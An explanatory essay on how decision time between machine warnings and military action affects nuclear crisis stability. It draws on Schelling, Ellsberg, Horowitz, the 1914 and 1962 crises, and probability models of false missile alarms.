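# Decision time in automated military systems and its effect on crisis stability

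## From a machine's warning to a military action

Decision time in automated military systems is the time between a machine's output, such as a missile warning or a recommended target, and the action that people or other machines take on it. A person who has time can check the output, look for a second source and consult others before using force. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains, or believes it gains, by striking first. The practical question is whether more or less time between warning and action changes the chance that a crisis becomes a war neither side wanted.

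Strategists have asked about decision time since the late 1950s. By 1957, the Soviet Union had developed a missile that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). The radar line that the United States and Canada had just finished building to detect bombers could not detect it. Much of nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, computers and communications through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons or withhold it) was developed around that half-hour limit. Military software is now used for much more than nuclear warning. Decision-support systems sort information and recommend targets or courses of action to a person. One of them, the American Maven Smart System, combines data from many sensors and detects and tracks objects,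 according to *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

### The chain of steps

The steps from sensor to weapon are detection, classification, a warning or recommendation, human assessment, decision, transmission of the order and weapon release. The American system for warning of nuclear attack includes all of them.

Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars pick up the missile in mid-flight. Classification has to separate a real launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare, and a threatening launch from a harmless one. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) describes the rules that US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear deterrence, issued for this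 work in 2011 and may since have replaced. Operators can adjust the balance between missing launches and raising false reports, but according to those rules "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

The military weighs speed against the risk of false reports differently for different users. Commanders of troops abroad want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, because short-range missiles arrive quickly. For an attack on North America, the rules require an unambiguous report, although both kinds of warning use the same satellites. In peacetime, an operator at a regional warning site must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out, but the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis or in wartime.

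People then assess the warning. The United States relies on dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains as the use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight that causes a false reading on an infrared sensor does not affect radar, so agreement between the two is much stronger evidence than a second reading from the infrared sensor. The President then joins an emergency conference with military leaders, who can advise but cannot overrule him. In a reconstruction by Global Zero (2020), which campaigns against nuclear weapons, his briefing may begin before radar has confirmed the attack. If he decides to retaliate, he identifies himself with a code, the Pentagon transmits the order, and crews launch. The launch itself takes time. A 1975 RAND study, which the National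 Security Archive (2019) lists among its declassified documents, estimated that land-based Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the President's decision.

Other systems have a shorter chain from warning to action. A ship's defensive gun can carry out every step from detection to firing by itself. In targeting, the software gives a recommendation instead of a warning, and an officer decides.

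### Window, resolution time and latency

Arguments about speed often mix three quantities. The *window* is the time available before acting becomes useless or impossible, and it depends mainly on the threat's speed and distance. *Resolution time* is the time needed to establish whether a warning is true or false. *Latency* is the time from the machine's warning or recommendation to the action taken on it, by a person or automatically. Commanders have little influence over the window but considerable influence over latency.

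A hypothetical case shows how the three interact. A radar detects an unidentified aircraft 40 kilometres from an air-defence battery, flying towards it at 250 metres a second. The crew must fire before the aircraft comes within 10 kilometres, or their missile will be useless. The aircraft will cover those 30 kilometres in 120 seconds, which is the window. The aircraft may be a bomber or an off-course airliner. The crew can find out by calling civil air traffic control, which takes 100 seconds.

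Suppose the battery's computer needs 60 seconds to classify the aircraft as hostile. The crew then have 60 seconds left, but their check takes 100, so they must fire or hold fire without knowing whether the classification is correct. Holding fire is also risky, because the aircraft may be a bomber. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes the same two risks for a President under time pressure, who might fail to respond to a real attack or might respond to a false alarm.

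A better computer raises the same warning after 10 seconds, which leaves the crew 110 seconds to decide. Air traffic control answers with 10 seconds to spare. Suppose the commander responds to the faster warnings by ordering crews to fire within 30 seconds of any hostile classification. A crew that takes the full 30 seconds then fires 40 seconds after detection, 70 seconds before the answer would have come, and so loses all the time the better computer gained.

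In symbols, let *W* be the window counted from detection, *p* the machine's processing time, *R* the resolution time and *L* the latency. The crew can fire both in time and with knowledge only if

*R* ≤ *L* ≤ *W* − *p*.

Faster processing lowers *p* and leaves more time on the right-hand side. An order to react quickly lowers *L*, possibly below *R*. If *R* is longer than *W*, faster processing cannot help. If the call had taken 150 seconds, for example, the crew would still have had to guess, even with an instantaneous warning.

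In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that faster recognition of a nuclear launch could give the decision-maker more time. But fear of losing a fast conventional war could also push states towards postures that reduce that time, such as launching on warning or giving local commanders advance authority to launch.

Doubt about an opponent's intentions is even harder to resolve. A second sensor can settle whether a missile is in the air but not why an opponent has sent ships to sea, so machines speed up detection far more than interpretation. RSIS notes that when China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, governments could see the ships and aircraft and still not know whether they were a political signal or preparation for conflict.

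The harm from acting too early also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. National Security Archive documents show that planners on the US National Security Council recognized this before the first missile-warning radars were ready. They saw that a President could send up bombers on a doubtful warning and call them back, but nobody could recall a ballistic missile.

### How long the window lasts

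The time available for a decision varies by several orders of magnitude. A missile flying at the speed of sound, about 340 metres a second, crosses the last two kilometres to a ship in six seconds. No one can check anything useful in that time, so the human decision about a close-in gun comes earlier, when an officer switches it to automatic. Air defence at tens of kilometres allows about a minute, as in the invented case.

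According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. It reports estimates that the President would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, estimates that he would have two to three minutes at best to weigh the options. These figures depend heavily on how much time is set aside for detection and launch.

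Leaders in a crisis usually have hours or days to make political decisions. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, places raising nuclear alert levels on that timescale, including dispersing bombers, submarines and mobile missiles. These steps can be dangerous even at this slower pace, because an opponent may read a dispersal meant for protection as preparation to attack.

### Crisis stability and strategic stability

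Acton traces the theory of crisis stability to Thomas Schelling's *Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which argued that fear of a first strike can create pressure to strike first. Acton himself defines the term narrowly, counting only incentives to use nuclear weapons that arise from fear that the other side is about to use them.

"Strategic stability" is a broader and much looser term than "crisis stability". In its narrowest sense, it means crisis stability plus arms race stability, the absence of incentives to build up nuclear forces. *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a study by Kurita from Japan's defence research institute, defines it this way. Some governments and writers also use it for the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, or for peaceful relations in general. "Crisis stability" suits the study of decision time better, because an extra minute to check a warning may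 plausibly matter in a crisis but has little to do with whether two states have good relations.

Crisis stability depends on more than hardware. Cold War analysts built mathematical models from the hardness of missile silos and the accuracy of the missiles aimed at them. Acton calls the resulting "first strike stability" necessary but insufficient, because the models left out emotion, pressure, bad advice and misperception. Time pressure does much of its damage through these factors, which is one reason its effect is so hard to measure.

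War can also start without a calculated first strike, because a leader who launches on a false alarm believes he is striking second. Inadvertent escalation is a step towards wider war that leaders did not intend and that results from error or misreading. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses the term more narrowly. It calls escalation accidental when a malfunction, human error or loss of control causes the act, and inadvertent only when a state acts on purpose without knowing that it has crossed an adversary's red line. Decision time matters for both, though more time to deliberate helps little once a weapon has gone off by mistake.

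### Three nuclear launch postures

Below, *launch on warning* means launching a counter-attack when one kind of sensor indicates an attack, before any warhead lands. *Launch under attack* also means launching before impact, but only after two independent kinds of sensor indicate an attack. *Riding out an attack* means waiting until after impact to decide how to respond. This requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with forces that survive a nuclear attack. The United States relies largely on submarines and on bombers that have left their bases for this capability.

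Official usage is less consistent. According to the National Security Archive, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff once defined launch on warning and launch under attack identically, as a launch after an attack is detected but before the first warhead arrives. The terms are still disputed. *Launch Under Attack*, an article on the defence commentary site War on the Rocks, argues that "launch on warning" is the better name for American policy even though the policy calls for multiple sensors. A reply on the same site, *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, cites a State Department fact sheet that denies the US has a launch-on-warning doctrine.

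The three postures differ in how much time they allow for a decision. Launch on warning lets leaders launch before a second sensor can confirm the attack. Launch under attack makes them wait for that sensor, but they must still decide before the incoming missiles arrive. Riding out the attack removes the deadline, but many of the missiles in silos would be lost. A government can also keep the option of a prompt launch without committing to use it. Under Ronald Reagan, a presidential directive stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners unsure what it would do.

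### Human control and automation bias

With a *human in the loop*, a system cannot act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it in time. With people *out of the loop*, it acts without anyone able to intervene. Horowitz and colleagues make a similar distinction between supervised autonomy and full autonomy. The first two arrangements affect decision time differently because an operator who does nothing, perhaps through distraction, delays the weapon when in the loop but lets it fire when on the loop.

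Since 2022, American policy has been to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the head of Strategic Command repeated this commitment and said that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". The two aims are compatible, but requiring a person's approval does not determine how much time that person will have to decide.

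More time does not guarantee scrutiny either. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz attributes it to overconfidence, which makes users less likely to look for and catch errors, and expects it to be worst when a technology is new and its reputation exceeds its performance. Later, people can distrust a system that has become reliable. In the invented case, a crew that believed the computer might never have picked up the telephone, however much time it had.

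### The available evidence

The evidence on whether longer decision times prevent nuclear war is indirect, because there has been no nuclear war to study. Each kind of evidence also has different limits. Strategic theory identifies leaders' incentives, and past crises show whether leaders acted on them, but historians rarely know how close a leader came to choosing differently. Probability models can be used to calculate the consequences of a shorter window, but the results depend on guesses about how often false alarms occur and how leaders respond.

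Nuclear early-warning records include real false alarms, none of which led to a launch. They show that warnings can be wrong, but are much weaker evidence of how often a wrong warning would lead to war. Air-defence accidents are a closer comparison because crews fired real weapons under time pressure, though at single aircraft and with far less at stake. Current military use of AI shows how quickly people approve a machine's recommendations, but mostly in wars already under way. Experiments can deliberately vary decision time and advice, but their participants know that nobody will die. Simulations and financial markets provide some evidence on how automated systems react to one another, but it applies less directly to armed forces. There is even less evidence on AI inside nuclear systems, and Horowitz judges that integration is at too early a stage for any empirical assessment of its effect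 on stability.

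## Why speed could make a first strike more tempting, and whether past crises bear this out

The best-known account of how fear alone might start a war is the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the American research institute RAND. It later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Even if two nuclear powers each prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, any advantage in striking first gives each a reason to fear the other, and that fear is a further reason to strike. The same can happen when a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly, but the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to. The householder can guess this and so has a reason to shoot first.

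### When fear feeds on itself

In Schelling's basic model, this spiral does not trap two sides that calculate correctly. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or error. If that probability is 0.2 for both, holding back is worth 0.64 to each side and attacking only 0.4. Neither has a reason to attack, each can see that the other has none, and worrying about the other's worries does not add one. If one side's probability rises above 0.5, however, the other attacks to forestall it, and the risk of war jumps to certainty.

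Mutual fear can still spiral if it raises the chance of an attack that nobody has decided on. A frightened householder may fire out of nerves, which frightens the burglar, which makes the householder more nervous. Schelling found that warning systems can create the same spiral between governments that act on calculation rather than nerves. A warning system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and on a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will require less evidence before it retaliates, so it becomes more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Depending on the numbers, this process either stabilizes or keeps escalating. Even if it stabilizes, both sides face a higher risk of war by false alarm than they would have chosen together.

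Latency matters in Schelling's theory because the standard of evidence includes how long a government will wait to be sure of an attack. Two governments might both gain by agreeing to wait longer, but Schelling saw that neither could check whether the other was complying. A waiting rule is only an instruction, so a commander can shorten it overnight without moving any equipment. Schelling also did not think better warning technology would always help, since some improvements may lead each side to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

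### The threshold for striking first

A simpler calculation shows how the speed of weapons affects the temptation. Let *F* be the loss a government expects if the enemy strikes first, *S* the loss it expects if it strikes first itself, and *p* the chance it gives to an enemy attack (no longer the processing time of the earlier example). If no war comes, it loses nothing. Striking costs *S* for certain. Waiting costs *F* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, or *pF* on average. Striking first therefore looks better when

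*p* > *S*/*F*.

With *F* = 100 and *S* = 80, the threshold is 0.8, so a government would have a reason to strike first only if it thought the chance of an attack was above 80 percent. Suppose it then acquires faster weapons, which can destroy more of the enemy's missiles before they launch. Retaliation would be weaker, so *S* falls to 40 and the threshold to 0.4. The government now has a reason to strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40 percent, even though neither side has become more hostile.

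In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, another RAND paper, Ellsberg (1960) called this threshold the "critical risk". He warned that if it was low enough, a Soviet strike could look rational even when based on the highly ambiguous signs of attack that every warning system occasionally produces.

Adding weapons to deter an attack can also lower the threshold for striking first. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. They would do great damage if the United States fired first, but Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy most of them in a surprise attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American missiles raise Soviet losses after an American first strike from 100 to 130, but after a Soviet first strike only from 80 to 82. The Soviet threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.63. The American threshold falls too, because the missiles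 make an American first strike more effective. Ellsberg thought Schelling's reciprocal fear mattered most when both thresholds were low.

He recommended submarines, airborne bombers, and hardened or mobile missiles, which can retaliate after a surprise attack but do little to improve a first strike. If these weapons make striking first as bad for a government as waiting to be hit, *S* equals *F* and the threshold is 1. The government would then gain nothing by striking first, even if it were certain of an attack.

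The assumption that peace brings no losses is often wrong in a crisis. Ellsberg noted that a limited war going badly, or an uprising at home, could make restraint look worse. If holding back brings a loss of *N* even when no nuclear attack comes, the threshold becomes (*S* − *N*)/(*F* − *N*). With *S* = 40, *F* = 100 and *N* = 20, it falls from 0.4 to 0.25. A government that is rapidly losing a conventional war could be in this position.

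### What a government can learn by waiting

The formula's most serious omission is the option of waiting and launching later. Suppose a check will establish whether an attack is under way. A government that waits for the result can still launch, but its loss, *T*, will be greater because some enemy weapons will already have landed. Waiting leads to no loss if the alarm is false, so the expected loss from waiting is *pT*. Waiting is therefore better than striking at once as long as *p* is below *S*/*T*.

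If *S* = 40, *T* = 60 and *F* = 100, and the government puts the probability of an attack at 0.5, striking immediately brings an expected loss of 40. Waiting with no means of checking brings an expected loss of 50, so striking is better under the simple formula. Waiting for the check brings an expected loss of only 30. The check raises the probability of attack above which an immediate strike is better from 0.4 to about 0.67.

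If the check takes so long that the enemy's full attack lands first, *T* rises to 100 and the threshold drops back to 0.4. Faster weapons can therefore make a first strike more tempting both by making it more effective and by leaving less time to check whether it is necessary. A faster sensor could make up for the lost checking time but would not make a first strike less effective.

No such check can show whether an enemy who has not fired intends to. Waiting can still help in that case, because leaders can lower *p* by negotiating, pulling forces back or making a concession. The formula leaves this out because it holds *p* fixed. It also assumes that leaders can estimate these quantities well enough to tell a chance of 0.35 from one of 0.45, which nobody could do in a real crisis. It is still useful for showing which way the incentives move.

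### How automation could add to the pressure

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer describe a severe political crisis in which two states have deployed swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. Each side's software must respond to signs of attack within a split second, by evading or by firing before the other side destroys its swarm. An exchange of fire could start because the software misclassifies sunlight as a rocket flame, or because of an unexpected manoeuvre or a simple malfunction. Neither side could have tested how the two swarms would interact, and no one would have time to double-check. Altmann and Sauer compare this with the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, but a stock exchange has an authority that can suspend trading, while states have no authority above them that could stop the fighting. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official,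 calls the same danger a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018).

In a flash war, machines would start shooting before any leader had made a judgement, and leaders would then have to decide whether to continue. This differs from Schelling's surprise attack because no leader has to believe that an attack is coming or conclude that striking first would be less harmful. Schelling argued in his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that accidents do not cause wars by themselves, because somebody has to decide to go to war in response. By that reasoning, a clash between swarms could remain a contained incident. It would be much more dangerous if one side's swarm damaged something the other side needs for its defence, such as radars or command posts, because that side's leaders would then feel they had to decide quickly.

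Altmann and Sauer also think autonomous swarms would encourage deliberate surprise attacks. Swarms put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, could be cheap, and are hard to defend against because they can come from many directions at once. They could attack the antennas, sensors and air intakes on which nuclear forces depend. Having this option would make an opponent more nervous even if the attacker had little confidence in such a strike. In the terms used above, the attacker's *S* falls, and the defender's estimate of *p* rises.

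Altmann and Sauer's argument was a forecast, since by their own account the kind of autonomous weapons they had in mind was not yet operational. Their evidence came from prototypes, Cold War experience and analogies with civilian software. They also limited the escalation argument to conflicts in which both sides have such weapons. Their claim that military competition will push people out of the decision has more direct support. They quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber warfare. He conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate.

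In his work on autonomous weapons, summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz treats speed and the loss of human control as separate matters. A very fast missile can still require a person's approval to launch, while a slow patrol drone may operate without any. A flash war requires machines that are both fast and able to act without human approval. The temptation to strike first requires only speed, so requiring human approval would not remove it.

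Horowitz's 2026 article traces how speed in conventional war could affect nuclear forces. Militaries want AI so that they can act before an opponent has finished deciding. A government facing such an opponent may fear that it will lose the war, or that its leaders will be killed, before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this fear could make launch on warning and delegated launch authority more attractive. Launch on warning means firing a country's missiles before enemy warheads can destroy them, which forces leaders to decide within minutes. Delegation protects against the loss of the leadership, but it gives the power to start a nuclear war to more people, some of whom may know little about the wider situation. Under time pressure, people also tend to rely on intuition instead of deliberate reasoning.

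Horowitz and colleagues add that a state at a serious conventional disadvantage may feel it must rely more on nuclear weapons. An automated conventional force could therefore affect nuclear stability even if neither side used AI in its nuclear systems. *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* (2020) makes the compatible argument that AI is unlikely to transform strategy on its own, but matters because it reinforces the destabilising effects of other advanced weapons.

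### Why faster machines might not lead to faster wars

Horowitz doubts that governments will be as careless with their most dangerous weapons as many of these arguments assume, because militaries want weapons that work and test them, and leaders usually try to keep control over escalation. Nuclear planners also already assume that a war may be going badly when the question of nuclear use arises, so a rapid conventional defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He makes an exception for states whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, since a purely conventional attack could put their nuclear forces at risk.

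Faster detection can make a first strike less tempting by giving leaders more time to check a warning. The benefit depends on whether officials use the extra minutes and how much they trust the system. They may accept a false warning if they trust the system too much, or ignore a reliable system that could have shown a warning was false if they trust it too little.

A secure second-strike capability reduces the need for haste much more directly. Schelling illustrated this with gunfighters. If each man could be sure of living long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim, neither would gain by drawing first. Schelling concluded that if both sides' retaliatory forces were invulnerable, there would be "less need to react quickly to what might prove to be a false alarm".

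Horowitz argues that a nuclear power's interest in automation depends on how confident it is that its forces would survive an attack. AI offers more speed but somewhat less reliability. A government that is sure its forces would survive needs the speed less, so it has little reason to accept the lower reliability. One that expects to lose its forces in the first minutes of a war may find the trade-off attractive. He therefore suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States, whose senior officials have sounded unenthusiastic about putting AI into the core of the nuclear system.

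Russia fits the theory less well. It has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has said that it is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's perceived inferiority to the United States in conventional forces, which may make it depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means that these choices depend on more than confidence in second-strike forces.

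AI may also weaken the confidence that would restrain its use. Drones and software that combines data from many sensors could help an attacker follow mobile missile launchers, and underwater sensors in narrow seas could help it track submarines. Horowitz is sceptical that this would make a disarming strike practical. To destroy a launcher, an attacker must send its position to a weapon and wait for the weapon to arrive, by which time the launcher may have moved. The attacker would have to destroy nearly all the launchers at about the same time, while the defender was trying to hide them. A government worried about its survival might still not be reassured, because it cannot inspect the attacker's software and will base its alert posture on what it fears the attacker can do.

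Horowitz admits that the evidence does not yet support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. Older crises can at least show whether time pressure and the advantage of moving first affected leaders as the theory predicts.

### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the standard example of military preparations moving faster than diplomacy. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that railways and army reserves made mobilisation hard to stop once it had started (the passage is reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation*, 2026). Stopping was also dangerous, because a country that paused while its neighbour continued could be unprepared for an attack.

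The final stage of the crisis was short. Nearly four weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July with 48 hours to reply, and it declared war on 28 July. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. The next day Germany gave Russia twelve hours to agree to stop, and it declared war on 1 August. For Germany, mobilisation led almost directly to an attack, because its plan called for troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilising so that the army could defeat France before Russia was ready.

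In *The 1914 Case* (1965), the political scientist Ole Holsti analysed the messages and records that officials in the main capitals produced during the 1914 crisis. As the crisis worsened, officials referred to time pressure more often and came to believe that their own side had few options left while their opponents still had several. These documents are good evidence of what leaders perceived but weaker evidence of what caused the war, because a government that has already chosen war has a motive to write that it has no choice.

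In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), the historian Marc Trachtenberg disputed the idea that mobilisation timetables forced leaders into war. He argued that political leaders understood that general mobilisation would mean war, and that Russia's leaders ordered it because they had come to see war as unavoidable. The Tsar's conduct supports the view that politicians still had control. He approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German Emperor, and approved it again the next day.

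Trachtenberg's argument is a strong objection to the claim that military machinery started the war by itself, but it does not show that the advantage of moving first was irrelevant. In terms of the threshold, Austria's attack on Serbia and the failure of diplomacy raised *p*, while the military disadvantage of mobilising second lowered the value of *p* at which leaders would act. A Russian government that thought war probable might have waited another week if it had lost nothing by waiting. Historians cannot test this, and most give at least as much weight to governments' aims as to the speed of their armies.

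### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis provides some evidence of what leaders do with extra time. On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that American aircraft had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. He and his advisers at first focused mostly on an air strike. Over the next four days, many of them moved towards a naval blockade, which Kennedy chose and then announced on 22 October.

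Kennedy and his advisers turned from an air strike to a blockade for several reasons. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile in Cuba, so a strike might have left some for the Soviet Union to fire. Some advisers objected that a surprise attack on a small country would resemble Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. A blockade would also give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to back down, and the air strike would still be available later. In a television interview in December 1962, Kennedy said that if he had had to act in the first 24 hours, he would probably have chosen less prudently.

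The advisers had those days partly through luck and secrecy. American aircraft had found the sites before most of the missiles were ready, and the Soviet government did not know that Kennedy knew about them. The Americans also did not know that Soviet forces on the island had short-range nuclear weapons, which could have made an early attack more dangerous than they expected.

Further delay did not make everyone more cautious. On 27 October, after Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba, the military chiefs pressed for a large air strike. The President's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the Air Force would respond to a shootdown by attacking an anti-aircraft missile site. Kennedy held back, and the crisis ended the next day, when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. If officers had been free to carry out the agreed response automatically,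 Kennedy would have had no chance to reconsider it.

According to *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016), Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even". That range includes the 0.4 threshold from the earlier example, but that does not mean he should have considered a nuclear first strike. His estimate covered every way a war might start, including an American attack on Cuba, whereas *p* is only the chance that the other side will strike if one waits. Much of the risk depended on what Kennedy did next, and a leader in that position can reduce it by being patient.

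The case is evidence that having days to weigh political choices helps. It is much weaker evidence that twelve minutes would be safer than six for a President who has just received a missile warning. It is also only one crisis, and nobody can know what the same advisers would have recommended under a 24-hour deadline.

### How rarely wars begin by pre-emption

The political scientist Dan Reiter found that states rarely start pre-emptive wars, meaning wars they begin because they believe the other side is about to attack. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), he examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classified only three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. If the advantage of moving first were a powerful cause of war, such wars should be fairly common.

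*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, which codes 79 major wars between states, gives a much higher figure of 29 percent, but this does not contradict Reiter's figure because it combines pre-emptive and preventive wars. A state starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it in later years. Governments usually have months to consider that choice, so the speed of weapons and warnings has little to do with it.

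Bargaining theory helps explain why pre-emption is rare. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* shows that a first-strike advantage causes war by itself only when it outweighs the costs of fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 20. War is then worth 30 to each state, and both would prefer any division that gives each more than that. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning to 60 percent, each will insist on at least 40, which leaves fewer divisions that both would accept. Acceptable divisions disappear only when striking first raises the chance of winning above 70 percent.

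A first-strike advantage too small to cause a pre-emptive war can still make other wars more likely, because it leaves less room for agreement, so a smaller misjudgement can prevent a settlement. Reiter's count would not show this effect, because he would have classified such a war by its main motive, perhaps territory, even if fear of moving second had helped to wreck the negotiations.

His finding is strong evidence against the belief that a crisis between heavily armed states is likely to lead to war merely because each could gain by moving first. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous a particular crisis is, because he counted wars and not the crises in which leaders felt this pressure and resisted it. His cases also don't include a war between two states with large nuclear arsenals, or one in which machines could open fire without a person's approval. Even a small chance of such a war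 would matter if it would kill many millions of people.

Israel's experience shows that the decision to strike first can depend heavily on things other than speed. In June 1967, its air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground within hours, one of the largest advantages a first strike has produced in modern war. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders had good intelligence that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, and the chief of staff asked for permission to strike first from the air. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she feared that Israel would lose American support if it appeared to start the war. Although she was almost certain of an attack and had only hours to decide, she judged that striking first would hurt Israel more politically than waiting would hurt it militarily.

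## Probability models of false alarms and decision time

Several analysts have tried to calculate how much a few extra minutes would matter after a missile warning by comparing how long false alarms last with how long leaders have before they must act. Their models use much the same American data, but the average wait for a false alarm that could cause a launch is over 19,000 years in one model, while in another there is an even chance of such an alarm during a single long crisis. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much evidence leaders would want before launching.

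### From launch to the last possible decision

In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) calculated how much of a missile's flight would be left for a decision. A satellite reports a possible launch within about 30 seconds, and its location and direction by the end of the second minute. Computers take another half-minute to classify it as a threat or not a threat. Radar must then also detect the missile, which takes another three to seven minutes depending on its path. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, needs about 30 seconds to declare high or low confidence that the attack is real.

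The President must decide at least three minutes before impact, because staff have to encode and send the order, and crews have to decode it, check it and unlock the missiles. Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic, to allow for shock, confusion and disbelief.

Marsh's basic timeline leaves 22 minutes between radar confirmation and the last possible decision for a land-based missile. It leaves 4 minutes for a missile that takes about 12 minutes to arrive from a submarine off the American coast. She calls these figures the "minimum time to resolution", but they measure the time left in the window for a check, not how long the check takes.

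Her more detailed calculation allows for slower detection and for NORAD's assessment. The President then has 17 to 21 minutes against a land-based missile, or 14 to 18 if launching takes six minutes instead of three. Against a submarine's missile he has at most three minutes, and none if launching takes six minutes or if the submarine fires from 500 miles offshore instead of 1,000.

Officers confer in up to three stages while the sensors keep tracking the missile. Duty officers at any of four command posts can call a *missile display conference* to examine a possible launch. If the sensor sites confirm what NORAD's screens show, its commander calls a *threat assessment conference*, which brings in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and can start preparations for bombers to take off. The President joins only at the third stage, the *missile attack conference*,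 which nobody had ever called when Marsh wrote.

According to NORAD's figures, few alarms got past the first stage from 1977 to 1983. Display conferences on possible threats rose from 43 a year to 255, but NORAD held only six threat assessment conferences, two each in 1978, 1979 and 1980. Marsh attributed the rise in display conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules on when to convene, so the rise is poor evidence that the danger was growing.

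### One kind of sensor or two

Marsh compared launch on warning with launch under attack, treating the six threat assessment conferences as roughly one false alarm a year. Under launch on warning, a single alarm could force a President to decide whether to launch, so a President might face that decision about once a year. Her lower limit for the average time until an accidental war is therefore one year. The actual time would be longer, because the alarm would also have to last long enough to convince a President whose advisers had low confidence in it.

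Under a launch-under-attack policy, false alarms could cause a launch only if a second one appeared on the other kind of sensor and overlapped with the first for at least three minutes, the time needed to launch. For a land-based missile, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms arrive at random, once a year on average, the chance of this is 27 minutes divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.005 percent. The average wait for such an overlap is then 19,467 years. Marsh considered even this estimate pessimistic, because she counted two alarms on the same kind of sensor as a match.

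This protection takes time. Leaders can wait three to seven minutes for radar when a missile takes half an hour to arrive, but against a submarine's missile the wait can use up all the time they have. Marsh's probability calculation does not account for this delay. In the submarine case, it gives an even longer average time before two false alarms coincide, about 58,400 years, because they have only nine minutes in which to do so. But the same short flight could prevent leaders from confirming a real attack in time.

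Marsh's two results differ by a factor of nearly 20,000, so it matters which posture the United States had. She wrote that it had a policy of launch under attack and not of launch on warning, but the National Security Archive describes launch on warning as a feature of American strategy since the late 1970s. Even allowing for officials' loose use of both terms, this disagreement leaves some doubt about how much evidence a President would have required.

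### When a false alarm outlasts the window

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated the danger from false alarms during a crisis, when leaders might not wait for a second sensor to confirm an attack. They used NORAD's false-alarm data and assumed that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, in which most alarms end quickly and a few last much longer. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack would occur in about 50 percent of lengthy crises. The estimate depends on both superpowers adopting launch on warning, which they thought both would feel forced to do because any other posture would leave almost no time to decide.

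A few persistent alarms would be enough to produce a figure like this. At the 1983 rate of 255 display conferences a year, a 30-day crisis would include about 21. If one in 30 outlasted the window, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of the 21 did.

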